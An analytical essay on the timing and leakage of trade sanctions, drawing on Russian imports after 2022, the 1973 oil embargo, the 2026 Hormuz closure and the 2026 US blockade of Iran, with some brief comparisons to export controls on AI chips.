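Car production collapsed within about three months of the invasion. In July 2022 it was still more than 80% lower than a year earlier, according to Simola. The government relaxed its safety rules that spring, and Avtovaz, which makes Ladas, built thousands of cars without airbags. Production resumed with simpler models like these and with Chinese suppliers. Measuring the recovery by the number of cars produced therefore misses the fall in quality.

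Imports of vehicles and car parts were down 64% in June, even though most of these goods weren't directly under the export bans at the time. They fell largely because foreign companies left and because of general trouble with payments and transport. They also fell quickly because a car plant needs a new set of parts for every car.

Russian airlines kept flying for longer than many people had predicted after the coalition banned sales of aircraft and spare parts. An airliner already in service needs new parts only as the old ones wear out, so the fleet behaved like the durable equipment in the earlier formula. Bilousova and colleagues saw signs of trouble with spare parts by the end of 2023. They also report that the number of civilian planes in the air fell by roughly two-thirds, but they cite only a social-media post, which is weak evidence for such a large drop.

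For the rest of the economy, Egorov and colleagues examined the accounts of about two million firms. They compared firms that had imported goods before the war that were later banned with other firms in the same industry. The importers' revenue fell by about 14% relative to that of the other firms, and by about 20% in science and technology. Firms with military contracts suffered about as much as the rest.

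The loss was about as large in 2022 as in 2023, even though the bans were not in force for the first two months of 2022. Stocks of parts therefore can't have delayed most of the damage past the end of 2022, but yearly accounts are too coarse to show when in that year it happened.

Firms also lost about 7% of their sales if one of their suppliers had relied on banned imports, but the study found no clear effect one step further along the supply chain. The 14% figure comes from comparing firms, so it does not measure the loss to the whole economy. Some of the missing sales probably went to competitors.

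### What evasion costs

Rerouted goods usually cost more. Korhonen and Simola (2025) found in *From sanctions to price surges* that the prices of sanctioned goods had risen, often drastically, even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. In one example from their research, reported by Fortune (2025), the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%, so the price about doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2). Because of such price rises, the doubling in the value of chip imports may also overstate the growth in the number of chips Russia received.

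CEPII (2025), a French research centre, attributes the price increases mainly to higher profit margins for suppliers in countries that have not imposed sanctions, and partly to transport and insurance costs.

Estimates of the markup differ widely because they compare different things:

- Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more for battlefield goods than China's other customers did, or four times the price.
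- The same study puts the markup over world prices below 50% for most of the war. That figure includes suppliers outside China, some of whom charged Russia the normal price or less.
- Chupilkin and colleagues find that Western brands became about 25% more expensive relative to neutral brands of the same product.
- Egorov and colleagues find no extra rise in the price per kilogram of banned products.

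Evasion could still have been expensive despite the last result, because Russian firms may have switched to cheaper versions of the goods. A kilogram of poor bearings at twice their usual price may cost no more than a kilogram of good ones did before the war. The ban would then leave the buyer with worse bearings, and the price data wouldn't show it.

A high price does little to stop a purchase if the part is a small share of the final cost. An army that badly wants a missile will pay four times as much for the missile's chips. An AI project spends a large share of its budget on chips, so it could afford far fewer if their price doubled. An export ban with the same leakage and the same markup would therefore hurt the AI project more, unless a government was willing to pay the difference.

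### Threatening the banks

Middlemen are easy to replace, but most need a bank. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order allowing the US government to impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. There was already some evidence that banks could help enforce the export bans. Chupilkin and colleagues found less rerouting through Central Asia and the Caucasus for goods that traders usually buy with letters of credit. These are bank guarantees of payment, and the banks at both ends have to check the customer. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024), in *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*, proposed relying on banks more generally.

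Banks don't publish the payments they refuse, so the order's effect has to be judged from trade figures. The markup that Russia paid China did not rise immediately after the order, as it might have if payments had suddenly become riskier.

India offers a clearer test. In 2023 it sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of one group of battlefield goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment. Sales rose sharply in early 2024, just after the order, and reached $69 million in June. In July the deputy US treasury secretary reportedly sent India's banking association a letter with a thinly veiled threat. Sales still climbed to $137 million in August, then dropped to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues see the drop as a sign of the threat's power, though they add that the two governments were also trying to balance their trade.

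If the letter was the cause, it took about two months to cut this trade by 95%. Counting from the order, the delay was about nine months, and the trade grew for most of that time. The general threat evidently didn't deter Indian sellers or their banks, but a specific warning probably did. Central Asian countries received similar warnings and also changed their behaviour.

Blocking one supply route was not enough to cut Russia off. China supplied about a quarter of Russia's battlefield goods before the war and now supplies at least three-quarters of the recorded total. A source close to the Russian government complained that China sometimes stopped payments and sometimes charged prices that were "outright robbery", according to The Moscow Times (2025). A second source said Russia couldn't have made a single missile without Chinese technology.

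In 2025 Russia's recorded imports of battlefield goods were still below their pre-war level, except for machine tools. Russia had bought most of its machine tools from coalition countries before the war. By 2025 it was importing more of them than before the war, at about four times the price China's other customers paid. Some trade may have returned to the older routes. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade* describes a report that shipments of some battlefield goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose in 2025. In July 2026 Risinger and Hilgenstock reported that the markup over world prices seemed to have fallen in recent months, but they did not yet know why.

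## Tanker and import records: the 1973 oil embargo

In 1973 a handful of large oil companies had to enforce the embargo. These companies already ran tankers and refineries all over the world, so they could reroute oil much faster than the middlemen who supplied Russia in 2022, who needed months to set up new routes.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. On 17 October Arab oil ministers met in Kuwait and agreed to cut production. Over the next four days their governments announced, one after another, that they would sell no oil to the United States. They also cut off the Netherlands, which had supported Israel. Saudi Arabia, which supplied half of America's direct imports of Arab oil, joined on 20 October. The governments took about two weeks from the start of the war to agree on the embargo, and there was no legal delay.

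### Oil already at sea

Mendershausen and Nehring (1974), in *Protecting the U.S. Petroleum Market Against Future Denials of Imports*, a report by the RAND Corporation for the US Defense Department, give American imports of crude oil and refined products month by month, in thousands of barrels a day:

| Period | From Arab countries | From other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–October 1973 (average) | 1,006 | 5,156 | 6,162 |
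| October 1973 | 1,336 | 5,189 | 6,525 |
| November 1973 | 1,035 | 5,829 | 6,864 |
| December 1973 | 228 | 5,718 | 5,945 |
| January 1974 | 32 | 5,323 | 5,355 |
| February 1974 | 59 | 5,162 | 5,221 |
| March 1974 | 103 | 5,112 | 5,215 |

In November, the first full month of the embargo, imports of Arab oil fell by less than a quarter, because tankers that had loaded before the ban were still arriving. The 1967 war had closed the Suez Canal, so ships from the Persian Gulf had to go round Africa and took more than a month to reach the US East Coast. Extra shipments from Venezuela and other countries more than made up for the drop, and total imports rose by 5%.

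Imports of Arab oil fell steeply in December, about six weeks after the embargo announcement. Total oil imports were only 4% below their pre-embargo average in December, then 13% below it in January, so the delivery delay for oil as a whole was nearer ten weeks.

Shipments also took time to resume after the embargo ended. Most of the Arab ministers lifted the ban on 18 March 1974, and the first large cargo, from Algeria, arrived on 10 April. Mendershausen and Nehring therefore date the embargo at American ports from December to April.

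### A forecast of 25%

On 13 November the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, published a forecast for the winter, *The Arab Oil Embargo and Its Impact on Winter Fuel Shortages* (Lindahl, 1973). Lindahl explained that Americans had not yet felt the real effects because oil shipped before the embargo was still in transit and demand for heating would not peak until late December.

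Lindahl estimated the shortage by adding up possible losses. The United States might lose 3 million barrels a day, or 18% of its demand, in direct shipments of Arab oil and in fuel that European and Caribbean refineries made from Arab crude. Canada might hold back another 500,000 barrels a day to replace its own lost imports. A cold winter and low stocks could push the total to 35%. Lindahl thought fuel-oil shortages of about 25% were most likely, and that even a mild winter and an early end to the embargo would probably not bring the shortage down to 20%.

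Mendershausen and Nehring report that from November to March, Americans used 14.5% less heating oil and diesel than the earlier trend implied, and 8% less than in the previous winter. Petrol use was 4.5% below trend, and electricity use was 7% below.

Even the 14.5% probably overstates the shortage. The previous winter was about 7% colder in the north-eastern states that burn the most heating oil, so people needed less this time. The figure also includes savings by families who turned down their thermostats because the president asked them to, as well as cuts forced on families whose suppliers had nothing to deliver.

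Lindahl's calculation was wrong mainly because he allowed for little replacement oil. He expected most other producers to be near capacity and every importer to be bidding for their oil. But Iran doubled its shipments to the United States, and Canadian shipments fell by about 180,000 barrels a day instead of 500,000. The Caribbean refineries also kept up most of their deliveries.

The size of the US loss depends on what the country would otherwise have imported. Compared with the average for January to October 1973, imports were about 21 million barrels higher in November and 87 million lower from December to March. The net loss of 66 million barrels was about four days of national consumption. But demand had been growing by 7% a year, and Lindahl cites an industry forecast, made before the embargo's effects were known, that imports would average 7.4 million barrels a day in 1974. Actual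 imports in the first quarter were 2.2 million barrels a day below that forecast, or 12% of forecast demand. They were only 0.9 million barrels a day below the 1973 level, or about 5% of what the country was using.

The country had no government oil reserve to fill the gap, only commercial stocks. We can't simply put those stocks into the earlier formula for stock cover, because suppliers run down their heating oil every winter, even without an embargo.

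### How the companies shared out the oil

Arab governments could refuse to load a tanker but couldn't stop a loaded one from changing course, so they depended on the oil companies to obey the embargo. The companies did obey, though some New York oil experts had doubted in October that they would. The Saudi oil minister said he was tracking every barrel and had computer records of where shipments went, including refineries in Trinidad and Canada that supplied the United States. Mendershausen and Nehring found no evidence that any company had tested what would happen if it disobeyed. The companies had wells and concessions in these countries and didn't want to lose them.

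But the ban covered only Arab oil, and the companies could send other oil anywhere. Suppose two countries each use 100 barrels a day. The first gets 60 from Arab producers and 40 from elsewhere, and the second gets 30 and 70. If Arab producers ban all sales to the first country but keep pumping 90 barrels a day, the companies can obey the embargo and still supply both countries in full. They send the second country all 90 Arab barrels and 10 from elsewhere, and send the first country the remaining 100 barrels of other oil.

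If the Arab producers also cut their output by a tenth, to 81 barrels, only 191 barrels are left in total. The companies can share these equally, so the country under embargo and the other country each lose 4.5%, all of it because of the production cut.

The Netherlands had got two-thirds of its crude from Arab countries, yet its crude imports from December to March were only 14% below their pre-embargo rate. In *The Reckoning*, a chapter of his history of the big oil companies, Sampson writes that the half-Dutch company Shell followed a rule of "equal misery" for all its customers. It trebled deliveries to the Netherlands from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran. Sampson also writes that the British prime minister, Edward Heath, summoned the heads of Shell and BP to his country house and told them not to cut supplies to Britain. BP's chairman replied that he would need written instructions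 on which other countries should go short, and Heath backed down.

Rerouting still took some time. Dutch crude imports averaged 14% below normal from December to March but only 6% below from January to March, so December's must have been nearly 40% below (4 × 14 − 3 × 6 = 38). Imports over the six months from October to March matched the pre-embargo rate, so those in October and November must have been more than a quarter above it, enough to make up for the later shortfall.

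The Dutch government didn't know in advance that oil would keep arriving. *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (Hellema, Wiebes and Witte, 2004) describes car-free Sundays and three weeks of rationing, although it had become clear within two months that oil was still reaching Rotterdam. In the spring of 1974, with the ban on the Netherlands still in force, Time's *The Netherlands* reported that giant tankers were unloading there as usual.

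Swapping like this requires enough supply from outside the embargo. In the example, the first country needs 100 barrels and non-Arab producers have 110. If they had only 20, rerouting could not meet the country's needs. A coalition that included every maker of the most advanced chips would put an AI project in the same position, at least for new chips bought directly. The project might still rent computing power from a company allowed to buy them, which would be a similar swap.

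Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard professor whom Sampson quotes, pointed out that Saudi Arabia had only four companies to watch, and that a hundred buyers with independent tankers would have been much harder to control. But having so few companies also weakened the embargo, because they could plan a worldwide reallocation of oil that a hundred small traders might not have managed. A sender that relies on a few firms to carry out an embargo therefore also has to tell them what to do with the rest of their supply.

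### Did the embargo itself do much harm?

People often use "the oil embargo" to mean everything that happened to oil that winter. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, separates the embargo from the price rise and calls the embargo a "token gesture" because rerouting spared its targets any major disruption. Mendershausen and Nehring took the embargo more seriously. Writing a few months after it ended, they thought it and the price increases had together turned an already troubled energy market into a crisis.

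If the embargo did much harm beyond that of the general production cuts, the countries it targeted should have lost more oil than those it didn't. The Netherlands was a target but did not lose more than the others. Hellema and colleagues conclude that some European countries the Arab states considered friendly suffered more from the embargo on the Netherlands than the Dutch did.

The United States is a harder case to judge. Its crude imports fell by 33%, more than twice the Dutch fall. But it produced most of its own oil, and Sampson puts the loss at 7.4% of its total supply, a somewhat larger share than other countries lost. CSIS's *The Arab Oil Embargo* (2013), from another Washington think tank, puts the worldwide loss at 4 million barrels a day, or about 7% of consumption. The two percentages were calculated differently, so the gap between them means little, but they suggest that only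 a small part of the US loss came from being singled out.

U.S. policy probably caused some of that extra loss. The government made companies that imported crude share it with other refiners, so a company that brought in an extra cargo might have to sell part of it to a competitor. Mendershausen and Nehring think this rule and the price controls led some companies to send crude to refineries in Europe, Japan and the Caribbean instead. Time's *Supply* quotes a Phillips Petroleum spokesman saying that several large companies were holding back imports because of the rule. Oil companies disliked the rule and had a reason to blame it, but it did give them an incentive to import less.

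The price rise did far more economic damage than the embargo, and it began first. On 16 October, before any of the exporters had announced an embargo, they raised their price by 70%, to just over $5 a barrel. The price later reached $12. Countries that were not embargoed had to pay the higher price too. CSIS reports an estimate that the price shock shrank the US economy by about 2.5%.

Still, the embargo may have helped to raise the price. Governments and companies feared the embargo would spread and bought oil to store. CSIS describes Japan looking for replacement oil at almost any price. Resources for the Future also blames nervous stockpiling for part of the price rise, but doesn't count this as an effect of the embargo. If fear of the embargo caused even a modest share of that buying, calling the embargo a "token gesture" is too dismissive. I know of no way to separate that share from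 the effect of the production cuts, which the embargoing governments announced in the same week.

The queues at American filling stations are poor evidence for any of these explanations. CSIS notes that there were local shortages as early as the summer of 1973. According to Sampson, stations were starting to close in November, but oil imports that month were the highest in the import table, so a fall in total imports can't have caused the closures. However, suppliers may already have been saving fuel for the winter.

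Price controls explain much of the queuing. When the price of petrol can't rise enough to bring demand down to supply, drivers compete by arriving early and waiting. Sampson describes cars waiting an hour or more with their engines running, which used up more petrol. The government also allocated fuel according to past consumption, so stations in places where demand had grown ran short.

The controls were only partial, however. Mendershausen and Nehring, writing at the time, report that the government held down the price of "old" crude, from established production, but let the price of new crude rise a good deal. This makes the controls a weaker explanation for why American producers didn't pump more. Resources for the Future, by contrast, says the controls kept newly produced American crude from earning the higher price of imported oil.

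Import records show that the loss of oil came two to three months into the 1973 embargo. Filling stations began to close after one month, so a newspaper reader at the time could have concluded that the embargo took only a month to work.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The 1973 embargo withheld oil from chosen buyers, but in 2026 Iran stopped most of the Persian Gulf's oil from leaving at all, so oil companies could not replace it by swapping cargoes. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February. Iran responded by attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's only outlet to the sea, with drones, missiles and small boats, and crews and insurers soon refused the trip. No legal process delayed the cutoff, but tankers that had already left the Gulf kept arriving for some weeks, as in 1973.

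Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait, a fifth of world supply. Brookings' *From chokepoint to crisis* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates filled the pipelines to their ports outside the strait. Together, these pipelines carry nearly 9 million barrels a day. Even so, the International Energy Agency (IEA), founded by oil-importing countries after the 1973 crisis, estimated that the affected countries' output was down by more than 14 million barrels a day. Iran kept exporting its own oil until the US blockade began in April.

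This time the importers had reserves. The IEA coordinated the release of 400 million barrels, the largest ever and enough to replace the whole loss for about four weeks. But the oil reached the market at 2.5 to 3 million barrels a day, so it filled about a fifth of the gap and looked likely to last until July or August. The stock-cover formula assumes that the owner of a stock can draw on it as fast as the shortage requires, which was not possible here.

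Luck also helped, because the world had a surplus of oil before the war and commercial stocks were high. China, which had nearly 1.4 billion barrels in storage, cut its seaborne imports.

Prices rose long before stocks ran out. By mid-May, American petrol cost about $1.50 a gallon more than before the war. Asian countries, which buy much of their oil from the Gulf, suffered earlier and more severely. In early June, more than three months after the closure, Brookings still described reserves as cushioning the shock for now. U.S. oil inventory had fallen to a 22-year low, according to The Maritime Executive's *Oil-Market Uncertainty Ahead as U.S. Inventory Hits 22-Year Low*.

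From March to September, the world produced on average 8 million barrels of oil a day less than a year earlier, according to IEA figures in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Consumption was 5 million barrels a day lower in the second quarter and 3.8 million lower in the third. Lower consumption therefore offset roughly half of the lost production, and stocks and the prewar surplus covered the rest. These figures don't distinguish people who couldn't get fuel from those who wouldn't pay for it. In November the IEA reported both higher costs and, in some cases, supply shortfalls, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Crisis Becomes the Biggest Threat to Energy Security, IEA Says* (2026).

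The 2026 loss was far larger than the 1973 loss in barrels, but closer to it as a share of world supply. The fall of 8 million barrels a day was about 7.5% of supply, compared with the 7% that CSIS gives for 1973. The two differed more in duration. In 1973 the Arab producers cancelled their next round of cuts on Christmas Day, about ten weeks after the first. The 2026 shortfall averaged 8 million barrels a day for seven months. By mid-November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels since the start of the war, according to an IEA figure reported in *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The emergency release equalled a seventh of that loss.

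In July, the oil market was beginning to recover (Schuler, *Oil Market Recovery Hinges on Hormuz Stability*, 2026). By August, renewed fighting had cut Gulf exports and was draining stocks again (gCaptain, *IEA Warns Oil Market Risks Mount as Hormuz Disruptions Drain Inventories*, 2026). Exports recovered almost completely in October, when world supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began and stocks rose by 52 million barrels.

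Crude exports fell again in November, to about 13 million barrels a day, about 80% of the pre-war level. Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026) reports that about a third of the oil goes by pipeline and the rest leaves at night on tankers. These sail close to the coast of Oman under American protection, with their location systems and crews' phones switched off, then transfer the oil to other ships waiting at a safe distance. Analysts think this is too expensive and too dangerous to last, and 26 seafarers have died since the war began.

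Five tankers reportedly struck mines on 30 November and 1 December. Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) lists Brent crude at $96.30 a barrel on 2 December. Oil prices fell back later that day as the attacks eased and American crude stocks rose for a fourth week, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Crude Inventories Rise for Fourth Week as Hormuz Attacks Ease* (2026).

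Crude oil supply is recovering faster than supplies of refined products and bottled gas, whose exports from the Gulf are still disrupted. Importing countries are speeding up the release of their emergency diesel. Although there is now enough crude, the IEA expects these countries to need those reserves until refineries around the world produce more.

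## Export and shipping records: Iran under sanctions and blockade

Foreign governments have tried to cut off Iran's oil exports three times since 2010, twice by threatening the buyers and their banks and once with warships. Because the target and the product stayed the same, it is easier to see the effect of the enforcement method. The comparison is imperfect because Iran was also at war in 2026 and had become less dependent on oil over the decades. Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, report that oil and gas fell from 96% of Iran's exports in 1979 to about 60% in 2018, as it sold more petrochemicals, farm goods and light manufactures.

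### The embargo of 2012

The sanctions of 2010 restricted investment in Iran's oil industry and Iran's access to banks, but other countries could still buy its crude. On 31 December 2011, President Obama signed a law threatening foreign banks with the loss of their American business if they handled payments for Iranian oil. This part of the law applied after 180 days, from 28 June 2012. On 23 January 2012, the EU agreed to ban Iranian crude, but it let refiners carry out existing contracts until 1 July.

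Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and most of the drop had come by the summer of 2012. Some buyers cut back before they had to. The EU barred its insurers from covering tankers that carried Iranian oil, and because European firms insured most of the world's tankers, Asian buyers had trouble finding ships. Exports then levelled off, partly because US sanctions law exempted countries that kept reducing their purchases. American officials wanted to cut Iran's income without causing a jump in world oil prices.

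The free-market rial lost more than half its value between the end of 2011 and October 2012. The loss of output is harder to measure. Laudati and Pesaran describe a study by Gharehgozli, who used a weighted average of 13 other countries' GDP to estimate what Iran's would have been without the new sanctions. By that comparison, the sanctions of 2011–2014 cost Iran up to 17% of its GDP. But the method attributes the whole gap between actual and estimated GDP to sanctions, including any part caused by bad economic policy at home.

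Exports recovered only after governments lifted the sanctions. The nuclear agreement of 2015 took effect in January 2016, and within months Iran was again exporting over 2 million barrels a day.

### The sanctions of 2018 and the trade with China

President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement on 8 May 2018. Firms had 90 days to wind down some kinds of business with Iran, such as trade in gold and cars, and 180 days for oil and shipping. When the oil sanctions returned on 5 November, the United States gave eight buyers, including China and India, waivers to keep importing Iranian oil. The waivers ended on 2 May 2019, 359 days after the withdrawal.

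Oil exports followed this timetable fairly closely. They fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to a little over 1 million that November, and below half a million by the summer of 2019. They fell further than in 2012, even though the EU, which had joined the earlier sanctions, opposed the new ones. European companies still stopped buying because they had more to lose in the United States than in Iran. The rial again lost more than half its value, in under five months, with much of the fall coming before the oil sanctions took effect.

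The recovery was also different, because the United States never lifted these sanctions. Iran found buyers in China, mostly small independent refineries known as teapots, which have little business that American penalties could hurt. According to gCaptain, Iran exported nearly 650 million barrels in the year to April 2026, or about 1.8 million a day, and most of it went to China. The sanctions took a year to reach their full effect, then lost most of it over the next six or seven years.

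By July 2026, evasion seems to have cost Iran little per barrel. The Straits Times' *Iranian oil hoard swells off Malaysia on weak Chinese demand* (2026) puts the discount on Iranian crude at about $2.50 a barrel below Brent in mid-July and $5 two weeks later. The discount leaves out what Iran spent on middlemen and on long voyages with tracking systems switched off, so the full cost of evasion was higher. Russia, by comparison, was paying several times the normal price for its battlefield goods.

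### How soon sanctions reached the economy

Iran has been under some form of sanctions for most of the period since 1979, which leaves no normal period for comparison. Laudati and Pesaran therefore measured how intense the sanctions were in each quarter from 1989 to 2020 by counting articles about sanctions in six American and British newspapers. They scaled the resulting index so that its peak, at the end of 2011, equals 1. News that governments had lifted sanctions lowers the index.

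Laudati and Pesaran then estimated how the rial, the money supply, prices and output responded. At the median sanctions intensity of 0.16, the rial lost about 5% in the quarter when sanctions rose and regained nearly 4% in the next. Output showed no clear response at first, but its growth was about 0.9 percentage points lower in the following quarter. They put the delay between new sanctions and lost output at three to six months.

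That estimate measures the delay from the news of sanctions, which may come long before a ban applies. The index peaked at the end of 2011, half a year before the American and European oil measures took effect. A lag of one quarter from that peak would put the first damage in early 2012, before the embargo began. This is possible, since by then the rial had fallen, making imports more expensive, and some buyers had left. But the lag is an average over 30 years of very different sanctions, so it can't date the damage in any one episode. Quarterly data also blur the timing, though less than yearly data do.

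The same estimates give a rough check on the 17% figure. Let ψ₀ be the effect of sanctions on growth in the same quarter, ψ₁ the effect in the next, and λ the share of one quarter's growth that carries over into the next. If the intensity stays constant, then

long-run effect = (ψ₀ + ψ₁) / (1 − λ) = (0.021 − 0.058) / (1 + 0.195) = −0.031

Sanctions intensity averaged 0.48 from 2012 to 2014, which implies that growth was about 1.5 percentage points lower per quarter and the economy was 16% smaller after three years. The agreement may be partly luck, because the 0.021 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if the true value is zero, the loss rises to about 24%. Neither figure includes the further damage from the falling rial.

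Laudati and Pesaran are unclear about how long the effect lasts. They call the effect on output short-lived, but in one of their simulations, a single quarter's rise in sanctions lowers growth by over 0.4 percentage points a quarter and still lowers it by almost 0.2 points two years later. About 83% of the variation in Iran's growth remains unexplained. Their finding on the timing of the rial's response is firmer, because it holds when they change the other variables in the model.

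The index may also mismeasure the severity of sanctions. Its value for the 2018 sanctions is 82% of the 2011 peak, although the 2018 sanctions reduced oil exports more than the earlier ones did. This may be because newspapers have more to report when several governments are negotiating than when one government enforces a rule for years.

### The blockade of 2026

On 13 April 2026, 44 days after it started bombing Iran, the United States announced a blockade of ships linked to Iran. On 20 March it had issued a one-month waiver that allowed Iranian oil exports, according to MarineLink, and Iran loaded about 2 million barrels a day in March. The United States suspended the blockade on 18 June, when the two countries signed a 60-day agreement, and resumed it on 14 July. During the 26-day suspension, Iran raised its exports and the amount of its oil at sea grew, according to AsiaOne's *Iran oil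 stuck at sea surges* (2026).

The navy's ships wait further south, between the Gulf of Oman and the Arabian Sea, rather than patrolling Iran's whole coast. They check vessels going to or from Iranian ports. Since they turn ships back there, the blockade needed no wind-down period and no help from Chinese refiners or their banks.

Reported loadings averaged about 740,000 barrels a day in July and 220,000 to 255,000 in August. gCaptain reports that Iran did most of July's loading in the first half of the month, so loading fell sharply partway through July, which the monthly average doesn't show. If nearly all of July's loading took place in that first half, Iran was loading up to 1.7 million barrels a day until the blockade returned and very little afterwards.

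Practically none of the crude Iran loaded onto tankers in August got past the blockade either. From the end of July to 26 August, the amount of Iranian crude on tankers behind the blockade line rose from 35.5 million barrels to 41.7 million. That is about 240,000 barrels a day, which matches the rate of loading. Even at the height of the earlier sanctions, in 2019 and 2020, some crude left through the strait every month.

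Loading then stopped almost entirely. gCaptain describes a Bloomberg analysis of satellite images that found no tanker at the crude terminals on Kharg Island, which handles nearly all of Iran's crude exports, between late August and mid-October. The images were at most three days apart and a very large tanker takes one or two days to load, so the analysis could have missed an occasional ship but not a regular trade. MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026) reports that the ship-tracking company Windward dates the last visible loading to 17 September. Windward judged this by how deep the tankers sat in the water, which it could do only for ships still transmitting their position.

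Windward suggests three possible explanations: the crude was going into tanks on land, it was being loaded unseen onto tankers, or Iran had cut production. The last is the most likely. Iran had been exporting about 1.8 million barrels a day, so 100 days without exports would leave 180 million barrels to store. The empty tankers that Windward could see inside the Gulf had room for only 24 million, less than two weeks' worth, and they weren't filling up. Iran must therefore have shut down many of its wells, unless it found a way to use far more crude at home. Shutting wells can damage equipment and makes restarting them slower and more expensive.

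### The oil already in Asia

The blockade could not stop oil that was already beyond it. Iran keeps crude on tankers off Malaysia and elsewhere in Asia until a Chinese refinery buys it, and in July this stock was large. The teapots, China's small independent refineries, had cut output because profit margins were thin, and some were buying cheaper crude from Iraq and its neighbours. Two weeks into the renewed blockade, Iranian crude was so plentiful in Asia that its price was still falling relative to Brent. By late August, buyers were getting far fewer offers and paying more, according to IranOilGas Network's *Iranian crude supplies to China declined amid U.S. blockade*. For about a month, anyone judging by prices in China would have thought the blockade wasn't working.

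Estimates of the stock differ because trackers count different ships.

| Date in 2026 | Iranian crude afloat (million barrels) | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July | 99.5 | All tankers beyond the blockade line | MarineLink |
| 26 August | 65.3 | All tankers beyond the blockade line | MarineLink |
| 8 September | 29 | Offshore stock, down from about 90 | ynet Global |
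| 28 October | 9.6 | Tankers in Asia and the Indian Ocean that were transmitting their position | MarineLink |
| 20 November | 3.8 at most | One anchorage off Malaysia | MarineLink |

The first two rows subtract the oil behind the blockade line from the total at sea. They show a fall of 34 million barrels in 26 days, or 1.3 million a day. Since no new oil was arriving, the stock-cover formula gives

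T = 65.3 ÷ 1.3 = 50 days

from 26 August, which is mid-October, three months after the blockade returned. This fits the forecast in early September that the stock could run out by October. It also fits the later figures, though the October row leaves out tankers with their transmitters switched off.

The November figure comes from MarineLink's *Iranian Floating Crude Storage Drops to Under 4 Million Barrels* (2026), in which Windward reports that the same anchorage held about 70 million barrels in January and 30 million in late March. Most of that decline came before any blockade. The blockade's effect was to keep Iran from refilling the anchorage.

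The June suspension made the stock larger. At 1.7 million barrels a day, 26 days of exports would come to about 44 million barrels, enough for another month of sales at the August rate. A pause in a blockade can therefore delay the shortage by longer than the pause itself, much as a long wind-down period does.

### What still gets out

Between July and 6 December, US forces turned back 166 commercial ships and disabled seven that refused to comply, according to Goldberg (2026), in *US forces disable tanker in Gulf of Oman after repeated blockade violations*. The latest ship disabled was a tanker that had tried several times to get past the blockade before a US aircraft hit it that weekend. The large crude tankers have not left, but other cargoes still do. Arab News' *Iran ships some LPG, jet fuel despite US blockade, data shows* (2026) described concealed shipments of liquefied petroleum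 gas and jet fuel in October. Political Wire's *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report of oil trucked into Iraq, refinery feedstock unloaded in the United Arab Emirates, and some oil shipped across the Caspian Sea.

EconoTimes' *Iran Moves an Estimated 180 Energy Cargoes Around U.S. Blockade* (2026) puts this trade at about $1 billion "in recent months". The US military says it has prevented more than $35 billion of Iranian crude exports in 2026. The blockade had been in force for 211 days of the year, during which Iran would normally have exported about 380 million barrels, so the military's figure works out to about $92 a barrel. That is close to the market price, so the figure is a reasonable estimate of the value of the oil that stayed in Iran. If the blocked exports were spread evenly over those days, about $24 billion of them fall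 after 14 July, and leakage is roughly 4%.

But Iran lost less income by December than the $35 billion. At the end of July, 99.5 million barrels were beyond the blockade line, worth about $9 billion at the same price, before discounts. Iran has since sold nearly all of that oil, although buyers may already have paid for some of it.

The United States is still closing gaps in the blockade. On 18 November its military announced that it would treat ships as trying to evade the blockade if they take on cargo at sea from a vessel loaded in Iran. The United States has also been pressing Turkey and Pakistan to restrict trade by land, according to a Bloomberg report in 凤凰网's *1美元兑换超300万里亚尔* (2026). Iran is trying to send more goods by rail to China. A railway can carry machinery and food, but replacing tankers that hold 2 million barrels each would take an implausible number of trains.

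### Blockade or war damage?

American and Israeli forces have bombed Iran on and off since February, so some of the losses might have happened without a blockade. For crude exports, the dates separate the effect of the blockade from that of the bombing. Iran loaded about 2 million barrels a day in March, during the heaviest fighting, slightly more than its average for the previous year. It was exporting heavily again in early July, so its wells and terminals still worked after the first months of war. When the blockade returned, exports stopped and loaded tankers piled up behind the line, whereas bomb damage would have left Iran short of oil to load.

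The evidence is weaker from the end of August. Loading at Kharg stopped at about the time of American strikes on the island, which Trump said on 30 August was being "blown to smithereens". Damage to the terminals could explain why they stood empty in September. But satellite images show at least two tankers at Kharg's jetties for bottled gas and sulphur in mid-September, so part of the port still worked. Damage would have made little difference to exports while the tankers couldn't leave, but it would matter once the blockade ends.

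No such separation is possible for the currency. The rial was already falling before the war, and its plunge set off mass protests in December 2025 and January 2026. A dollar cost more than 2 million rials in August (Hilotin, *Iran currency plunges to record low as US$ breaks 2 million rials*) and up to 3.04 million by 29 November (Xinhua, *Iran's currency hits record low*, 2026). According to the Bloomberg report, the rial has lost nearly half its value since the war began, which implies a starting rate of around 1.6 million to the dollar. It therefore lost about 20% of its value in the first six months and a third of the remainder in the next three.

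The faster fall came while the stock in Asia was running out, as one would expect if the stock had been protecting Iran's income. But the timing doesn't match closely. The rial was fairly stable from October into late November, after most of the oil was gone, then lost over 10% in a week. The United States also introduced new restrictions on trade by air and land in those same weeks, and Trump was threatening a new round of strikes.

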